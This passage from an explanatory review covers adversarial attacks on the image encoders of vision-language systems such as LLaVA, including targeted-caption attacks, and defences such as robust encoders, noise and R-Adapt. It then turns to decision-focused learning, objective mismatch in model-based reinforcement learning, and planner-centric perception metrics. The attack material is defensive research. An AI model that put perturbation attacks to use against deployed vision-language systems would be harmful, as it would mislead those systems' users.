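| Third run | 6.4 million at 336 × 336 | 128 million at 336 × 336 |
| Final training budget | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| Captions | from the web | half from the web, half machine-written |

Higher resolution would also help the model read text, and training at 8/255 would help in a test at 8/255. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because the smaller AdvXLCLIP-L also beats AdvXL-H on every measure in the comparison.

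If AdvXLCLIP-H is ΔCLIP, the two stages clearly favour different encoders. AdvXL-H is the better ImageNet classifier, with 83.9% clean accuracy and 69.8% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 74.8% and 60.0% for ΔCLIP. A developer who chose by these scores, even the robust ones, would have picked the encoder that performs worse in LLaVA.

Malik, Naseer and Khan propose a test that takes less compute and can be run before training the whole system. They fit a linear map from a robust encoder's features to CLIP's embeddings, then measure how well the result classifies adversarially perturbed images from many datasets. AdvXL-H did well on this test and encoders trained only on ImageNet did badly, which matches the later results in LLaVA. But only one of the ImageNet-only encoders was tested in LLaVA, and it was also much smaller than AdvXL-H. So the evidence doesn't show whether the test can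 distinguish between encoders with similar robustness, or whether the captions or the amount of data matter more.

### Adversarial training of the whole system

Developers can also apply adversarial training to the connecting network and the language model. Malik, Naseer and Khan tried this with a fragile and a robust encoder, which they kept fixed:

| Encoder | Training of the other parts | Captioning, clean / attacked | Questions, clean / attacked |
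|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | Ordinary | 100.3 / 1.1 | 54.5% / 0% |
| Original CLIP | Adversarial | 54.8 / 0 | 36.5% / 0% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Ordinary | 96.1 / 41.6 | 51.9% / 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Adversarial | 92.1 / 43.5 | 49.4% / 30.2% |

With the original CLIP, the training almost halved the clean captioning score and produced no robustness, probably because the attacked embeddings no longer contain the information needed for the right answer. If an altered picture of a cat has the same embedding as a picture of a truck, no later stage can distinguish them, and training on such examples teaches the language model to rely less on the image. This is an extreme case of the upstream error that Wu and colleagues describe.

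Wang, Xie and colleagues had already found that a LLaVA system with the original CLIP encoder "completely crashed" under adversarial training. They also updated the encoder during that training, at a twentieth of the usual learning rate, so a fixed encoder can't be the only cause of the failure.

The training also helps when the encoder is already robust, but the gain may not outweigh the loss on clean images. In captioning, it adds 1.9 points under attack and loses 4.0 on clean images, so it gives a net gain only if attackers alter more than about two thirds of the images. For question answering, the threshold is about 37%. Wang, Xie and colleagues got larger gains by training ΔCLIP's system at 8/255. Accuracy on VQAv2 under an 8/255 attack rose from 41.1% to 52.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 74.8% to 69.5%.

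The two groups disagree about whether to update the encoder during this training. Malik, Naseer and Khan found that updating it lowered the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, and they recommend keeping it fixed. Wang, Xie and colleagues updated theirs and still improved robustness, but they did not report results with a fixed encoder. Their very low learning rate for the encoder may have preserved most of what it had already learned.

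The success rate of attacks that try to make a system output a particular text can be a misleading measure of a defence. At a perturbation size of 16/255, such attacks succeeded on 65% of images with FARE and 27% with TeCoA, although TeCoA's captions were worse. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that the TeCoA system tends to give answers that have little to do with the image. Altering an image would not affect a system that ignores it, just as it would not affect a classifier that always answers "stop".

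### Attempts to keep both accuracy and robustness

Two studies from 2026 tested ways to protect the original CLIP without replacing its weights. Malik, Naseer and Khan added random noise to each image before it reached the encoder. This raised LLaVA's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of systems with robust encoders, and had little effect on its scores on clean images.

The noise works because the attacked embeddings are unstable. An attack depends on a very specific change to the image, which random noise disturbs more than it disturbs an ordinary photograph. With noise, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of attacked and clean images rose from 0.53 to 0.71. The defence held up when the attacker averaged over many noisy copies of the image, but the researchers say that it doesn't cover attackers with full knowledge who adapt to it. Noise is therefore a simple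 protection for a service whose defences outsiders can't inspect, but it doesn't replace a robust encoder elsewhere.

In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced CLIP's layers with FARE's one after another, starting at the input, to find which parts of a robust encoder stop the perturbation. On Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects, replacing only the first layer raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.0%. Replacing part of the next block as well raised it to 80.7%, close to the maximum. Replacing the deeper layers added little robustness and reduced accuracy on datasets other than ImageNet.

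The early layers seem to work as a filter. FARE's first layer suppresses fine detail, where much of the perturbation lies, and its first attention block produces almost the same output for every image. Nie and colleagues imitated both effects in a method called R-Adapt, which leaves all of CLIP's weights unchanged. It blurs the image slightly and mixes a fixed pattern into the output of the first attention block, or replaces that output completely. The pattern can come from CLIP's own response to a plain white image, which requires no training, or from training on 2,000 attacked images. The table gives averages over 16 datasets:

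| Encoder | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.8% | 0% | 0% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 52.8% | 53.7% |
| R-Adapt, no training | 66.2% | 48.4% | 39.2% |
| R-Adapt, trained pattern | 67.0% | 57.2% | 53.5% |

On these figures, R-Adapt recovers most of the clean accuracy that FARE loses and is about as robust, but the attacks were probably too weak to establish its robustness. FARE loses only 3.4 points under AutoAttack here, whereas Wang, Xie and colleagues lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 70.8% to 35.4% with the same budget and two of AutoAttack's methods. AutoAttack should also do at least as much damage as plain PGD, yet R-Adapt without training scores 9 points higher against AutoAttack than against PGD. Blurring alone raised accuracy on Caltech-256 from 0% to 57.5%, which is surprisingly high for a simple operation that an attacker can take into account.

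Nie and colleagues also used R-Adapt in LLaVA, with 300 photographs and an attack budget of 16/255. Training the pattern at the same budget raised the share of captions that correctly named the attacked object from 21.3% to 85.3%, while the share on clean images fell only from 100% to 99.3%. With a pattern trained at 4/255, the share under attack was 38.7%, so this protection depends heavily on anticipating the attacker's budget.

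## Training a model for the final decision instead of its own accuracy

Decision-focused learning is meant to prevent stage mismatch by training a predictor on the quality of the decisions its predictions lead to. It suits pipelines that end in an optimisation program, such as a route planner that receives predicted travel costs and returns the cheapest route.

### The cost of a wrong decision as a training loss

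Suppose two routes truly cost 10 and 11, and the planner takes whichever has the lower predicted cost:

| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Squared error | Chosen route | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 10 | 11 | – | – | – |
| Predictor A | 10.8 | 10.6 | 0.80 | 2 | 1 |
| Predictor B | 13 | 15 | 25 | 1 | 0 |

Predictor A's squared error is 31 times smaller than Predictor B's, but A ranks the two routes in the wrong order, so the planner takes the more expensive one. Predictor B's estimates are far off for both routes but still lead the planner to the right choice.

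Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed training on the excess cost itself, which they call the SPO loss and others call regret:

SPO loss = c · w(ĉ) − c · w(c)

Here c is the list of true costs, ĉ is the list of predicted costs, and w(·) is the decision the optimiser makes for a given list of costs. The loss is 1 for predictor A and 0 for predictor B.

An example with 20 data points illustrates the difference for two roads whose costs are curved functions of a single input. Straight lines fitted to each road's costs by least squares stay close to the data but cross in the wrong place, so the planner picks the wrong road for a range of inputs. Lines trained on the SPO loss fit the data very poorly, but they cross almost exactly where the true costs do, and the planner makes no wrong choices on the training data.

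### Getting a gradient from a discrete choice

The SPO loss, like a count of mistakes, has no gradient that training can follow. If predictor A's prediction changes from 10.8 to 10.7, the chosen route and the loss stay the same. The loss then drops suddenly from 1 to 0 once route 1 has the lower prediction.

Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore use a smoother loss, SPO+, which is never lower than the SPO loss:

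SPO+ loss = max over all permitted decisions w of (c − 2ĉ) · w, plus 2ĉ · w(c), minus c · w(c)

For the two routes, the loss simplifies to the larger of 0 and 1 − 2g, where g is the predicted cost of route 2 minus that of route 1. Predictor A has g = −0.2, so its loss is 1.4. Predictor B has g = 2, so its loss is 0.

The slope of the SPO+ loss is 2 × (w(c) − w(2ĉ − c)), so computing it takes only two runs of the ordinary optimiser. For predictor A, the optimiser picks route 1 when given the true costs and route 2 when given 2ĉ − c, which is (11.6, 10.2). The slope is therefore +2 for route 1's prediction and −2 for route 2's. One training step of size 0.1 changes the predictions to 10.6 and 10.8, so the optimiser now correctly picks route 1. A second step changes them to 10.4 and 11.0, which reduces the loss to zero.

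Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimising SPO+ also minimises the true excess cost if the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their mean. The proof assumes complete knowledge of the data distribution.

Another approach is to smooth the decision instead of the loss. Adding a small quadratic penalty to the optimiser's objective can make it return a blend of routes, such as 40% of route 1 and 60% of route 2 for predictor A. These shares change gradually with the predictions. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) shows that the gradient of the regret is then the ordinary prediction error with the irrelevant parts removed. Predictor A's errors are +0.8 and −0.4. An error shared by both routes can't affect the choice, so subtracting their average of 0.2 leaves +0.6 and −0.6. Training on this lowers route 1's prediction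 and raises route 2's, as SPO+ does. The paper's method, PEAR, computes the gradient from the constraints that limit the current solution.

### When accuracy is the better target

Training on decisions helps most when the predictor is too simple to fit the data, because some errors are then unavoidable and training can shift them to where they do little harm to the decision. Lee, Jin and Lee tested this with a linear predictor of road costs on a small grid, where the true costs were polynomials of increasing degree. With degree 2, regret was 0.14% of the optimal cost after training for accuracy and 0.12% after training with SPO+, a decision-based loss. With degree 8, the figures were 15.4% and 4.4%.

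Training for the final decision can also lead to worse decisions than training for accuracy. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) proves for a broad class of problems that training for accuracy gives lower regret if the model can represent the truth and has enough data. An experiment in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) fits this result. On its simplest benchmark, of degree 1, training on squared error with 200 examples gave a regret of 16.1%, compared with 16.8% for SPO+, which trains for the decision. That difference is small, but training took 1.4 seconds with squared error and 130 seconds with SPO+.

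### Dynamics models that predict well and control badly

In model-based reinforcement learning, a dynamics model learns to predict how a robot's state will change after each action, and a controller uses these predictions to choose actions. Developers usually train the dynamics model to maximise likelihood, the probability it assigns to the next states actually observed. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a higher likelihood also leads to a higher reward for the controller.

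"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" reports on 1,000 trained models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah. Models that assigned a higher likelihood to data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, though with many exceptions. On data covering the whole range of states and actions, likelihood and reward had no clear relationship. Most of those states never occur in a successful run, so a model's accuracy on them is a poor predictor of how well it works for control.

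The best time to stop training also differed between reward and held-out loss. For cart models trained on data covering all states, the reward peaked and then fell, while the loss on held-out data was still slowly improving after 500 passes.

In a more direct test, Lambert and colleagues took a cart model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, which holds only about 1% of the weights, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. They got the reward down to 98 while the likelihood slightly improved. This shows that a high likelihood doesn't guarantee good control. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a bad model, because the researchers were deliberately looking for one.

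The proposed remedy was to give training examples less weight the further they lie from the best known path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best path in advance. Restricting the data too closely to that path made control worse, because the real controller strays from it and needs predictions for states that are rare in the model's training data. Specialising a model for its task can thus make it less robust even when the task stays the same.

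A later survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, says it is still unresolved how best to learn the dynamics model. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) raises the same problem for the simulated people that robots train with. Developers mostly judge these simulations by how closely they resemble real behaviour, not by how much the robots learn from them.

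### Judging a car's perception by its effect on the plan

Developers can also use the downstream task to evaluate a model without using it for training. In the KITTI case, whether a new depth model counted as an improvement depended on the error measure. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) proposes a measure for object detectors that depends on what the car would do next.

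They trained a neural planner on about 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Given a map and a list of detected objects, the planner assigns a probability to each place where the car might be over the next few seconds. The score, called PKL, compares the planner's output for the true objects with its output for the detected ones:

PKL = the sum over future moments t of D(planner's probabilities given the true objects, planner's probabilities given the detected objects)

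D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a perfect detector scores zero. Suppose that, given the true objects, the planner assigns a probability of 90% to "drive on" and 10% to "brake". If a detector misses a car parked far from the road, these probabilities hardly change and PKL stays near zero. If a detector reports a non-existent car directly ahead, they might change to 20% and 80%, which gives a PKL of 1.15. A count of mistakes would score the two detectors equally.

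When Philion and colleagues removed cars from the detections, the standard nuScenes score was about the same whether the missing cars were near or distant, fast or slow. PKL was much worse when they were near or fast. The researchers then took 75 scenes where the two scores disagreed and asked people which of two sets of errors in the same scene was more dangerous. In 79% of the 730 responses, people chose the set that PKL rated worse.

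This is good evidence that PKL better reflects how dangerous errors look to people, but the study did not measure crashes or actual driving. The errors were artificial, and some comments suggested that the participants, recruited online, had misunderstood the task. PKL also fails to penalise errors that the planner doesn't respond to. One of the best-scoring scenes contained several false detections of pedestrians, which didn't matter because the car was waiting at a traffic light. Philion and colleagues acknowledge that a taxi looking for its passenger would need those detections to be right. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) adds that scores of this kind are comparable only if they come from the same planner, and that developers should verify the planner first.

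### What happens when the decision changes

Suppose the planner can also choose a train with a known cost of 12. With predictor A, the planner still chooses route 2, for an excess cost of 1. Predictor B predicts costs of 13 and 15 for the two routes, so the planner now takes the train, for an excess cost of 2. Predictor B now leads to a worse decision than predictor A, although it led to a better one when the two routes were the only options.

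In *Geometric Identification in Predict-Then-Optimize Learning*, Xu, Mou and colleagues (2026) examine why training for the final decision can leave predictions inaccurate. In one of their examples, the true cost is always between 1 and 2, and the best decision is the same for every positive cost. Any prediction of 1 or more, even 1,000, has the lowest possible SPO+ loss. They prove that, under a symmetry assumption, SPO+ determines the relevant part of the prediction only if every possible error in that part would change the best decision for some of the costs that occur.

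Lee, Jin and Lee measured how much this matters. They trained predictors for one decision, then changed the decision without changing how the costs arose. In the road task, the new trips ran between the other two corners of the grid, with the vertical roads reversed. In the knapsack task, which is to pick the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit, they changed the limit from 50% of the items' total weight. The table gives regret before and after the change:

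| Task | Change | Trained for accuracy | SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, degree 2 | Other corners | 0.14% → 0.14% | 0.12% → 9.4% |
| Roads, degree 8 | Other corners | 15.4% → 14.0% | 4.4% → 43.4% |
| Knapsack, degree 8 | Limit of 30% | 2.3% → 4.3% | 0.8% → 2.0% |
| Knapsack, degree 8 | Limit of 90% | 2.3% → 2.7% | 0.8% → 3.1% |

The risk is clearest on the degree-2 roads, where training with SPO+ gained 0.02 points on the original trips and lost about 9 on the new ones. SPO+ probably learned mainly about the roads that matter for the original trips, whereas accuracy training treats all roads equally. In the knapsack task, SPO+ kept its advantage under the tighter limit and lost it only when almost everything fitted, so the decision was which few items to leave out.

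PEAR was less fragile than SPO+, but its regret on the degree-8 roads still rose from 4.2% to 21.4%, which was worse than accuracy training. The investment task had the same reversal. Under the original rules, regret was 85% for PEAR and 91% for accuracy training. Once the rules allowed limited bets on falling prices, it was 124% for PEAR and 120% for accuracy training. With regret that high, neither predictor was much use for investing.

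Xu and colleagues' results on real data were more favourable to decision-focused learning. On KuaiRec, a recommendation dataset, SPO+ had lower regret than accuracy training whether the system recommended 5, 10 or 15 items. In an investment task with a relaxed limit on each industry, the methods had almost equal regret, although their prediction errors differed by up to a factor of seven. In an energy-scheduling task, SPO+ had lower regret only under the largest price shift tested, and its results varied so much between training runs that the difference may be due to chance. These changes were milder than reversing the roads, since a system that picks the best ten items mostly relies on the same ranking as one that picks the best five.

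### Attacks and disturbed inputs

Decision-focused learning can't in general avoid the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to changed inputs. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that ordinary two-class classification is a special case of their framework, in which the SPO loss counts mistakes. The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues is therefore also a decision problem, and their limit on robust accuracy applies however one trains the predictor.

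In *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, Farhat (2023) attacked ten decision-focused methods and an accuracy-trained baseline on three problems. Each attack changed every input value by a small fixed amount in the direction that increased either the prediction error or the regret.

On a knapsack problem built from Irish electricity prices, many models made good decisions from very inaccurate predictions. The models with the lowest regret before the attack were the most robust when the attack targeted prediction error and the least robust when it targeted regret. SPO followed this pattern, while the accuracy-trained baseline was among the most stable. On an investment problem and a pathfinding problem on game maps, predictions were more accurate and nearly all methods were robust, with SPO among the most stable on the maps. Farhat concludes that models are more vulnerable if they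 make good decisions from very inaccurate predictions.

This is plausible, but the evidence comes from tests on three problems with a weak, single-step attack. The comparison also favours the baseline, which faced only the attack on prediction error because it had no decision loss to attack. Farhat could have tested the baseline with attacks made for the other models. Stability is also an imperfect measure, since a model that already makes poor decisions has less room to get worse.

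Robust training is possible here too. Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan (2026), in *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*, point out that the usual SPO method assumes exact inputs, but real inputs may be regional weather figures or patients' own reports of their habits. Their version minimises regret under the worst disturbance within a limit, much as adversarial training does for classification. It beat the standard method in their experiments on a network-flow problem. They show that it can do better only under certain conditions, so the extra protection isn't always worth having.

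Even without disturbances, a model with low average regret can still make rare, large mistakes. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) notes that the common substitute losses target average regret. A route planner with an average regret of one minute could delay one trip in sixty by an hour.

### Several users, missing gradients and retraining

A predictor often serves more than one decision. If a delivery firm also uses predictor B to promise arrival times, its promises will be off by 3 or 4, while promises based on predictor A would be off by less than 1. Developers could train on a weighted sum of both users' losses, but someone would have to set the weights, and the sum would leave out any users that the model's owners don't know about.

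Adding a penalty for prediction error is a simpler compromise. Xu and colleagues tried it on KuaiRec:

| Training | Prediction error | Regret, 5 items | Regret, 10 items | Regret, 15 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 58.9 | 54.0 | 71.0 | 82.7 |
| SPO+ | 71.7 | 50.6 | 66.3 | 76.9 |
| SPO+ with a penalty | 58.0 | 51.0 | 66.7 | 77.4 |

The combination beat accuracy training on every measure and lost little of SPO+'s advantage, so good predictions and good decisions did not conflict here. In the investment task, however, the penalty did not reduce prediction error, and training became unstable when the penalty was large.

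Some pipelines don't fit these methods. SPO+ can handle an optimiser without gradients, but only if the predictions are costs that the optimiser adds up, so it doesn't cover a prediction that determines which options are allowed, such as whether a bridge can carry a lorry. It also needs the true cost of every option during training, whereas a navigation service mostly learns the travel times of roads its users took.

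Running the optimiser during training is slow too. In Lee, Jin and Lee's experiments, SPO+ reached the ten-minute time limit in every knapsack setting. *DF2* (Kong, Mu and colleagues, 2023) lists further errors that arise when a model predicts a whole probability distribution, caused by a wrongly chosen distribution, limited samples and approximate gradients. Lambert and colleagues report that training dynamics models directly on reward has proved hard to scale to complex systems. Joint training can fail even where every part is differentiable, as in vision-language models.

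A new decision may also require a new predictor. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) makes this point about dynamics models, which can often overfit to one task tolerably until the environment changes. Continual retraining can help if the true costs become known soon after each decision. The methods in *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) update the predictor after each decision. In simulations, they did better than online versions of accuracy training and SPO in both stable and changing conditions.

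If joint training is impractical, developers can train several candidates for accuracy and choose the one that gives the best downstream result, as they can when choosing a base model to fine-tune. When the planner changes, they can repeat the comparison with the models they already have and retrain only if none is good enough.
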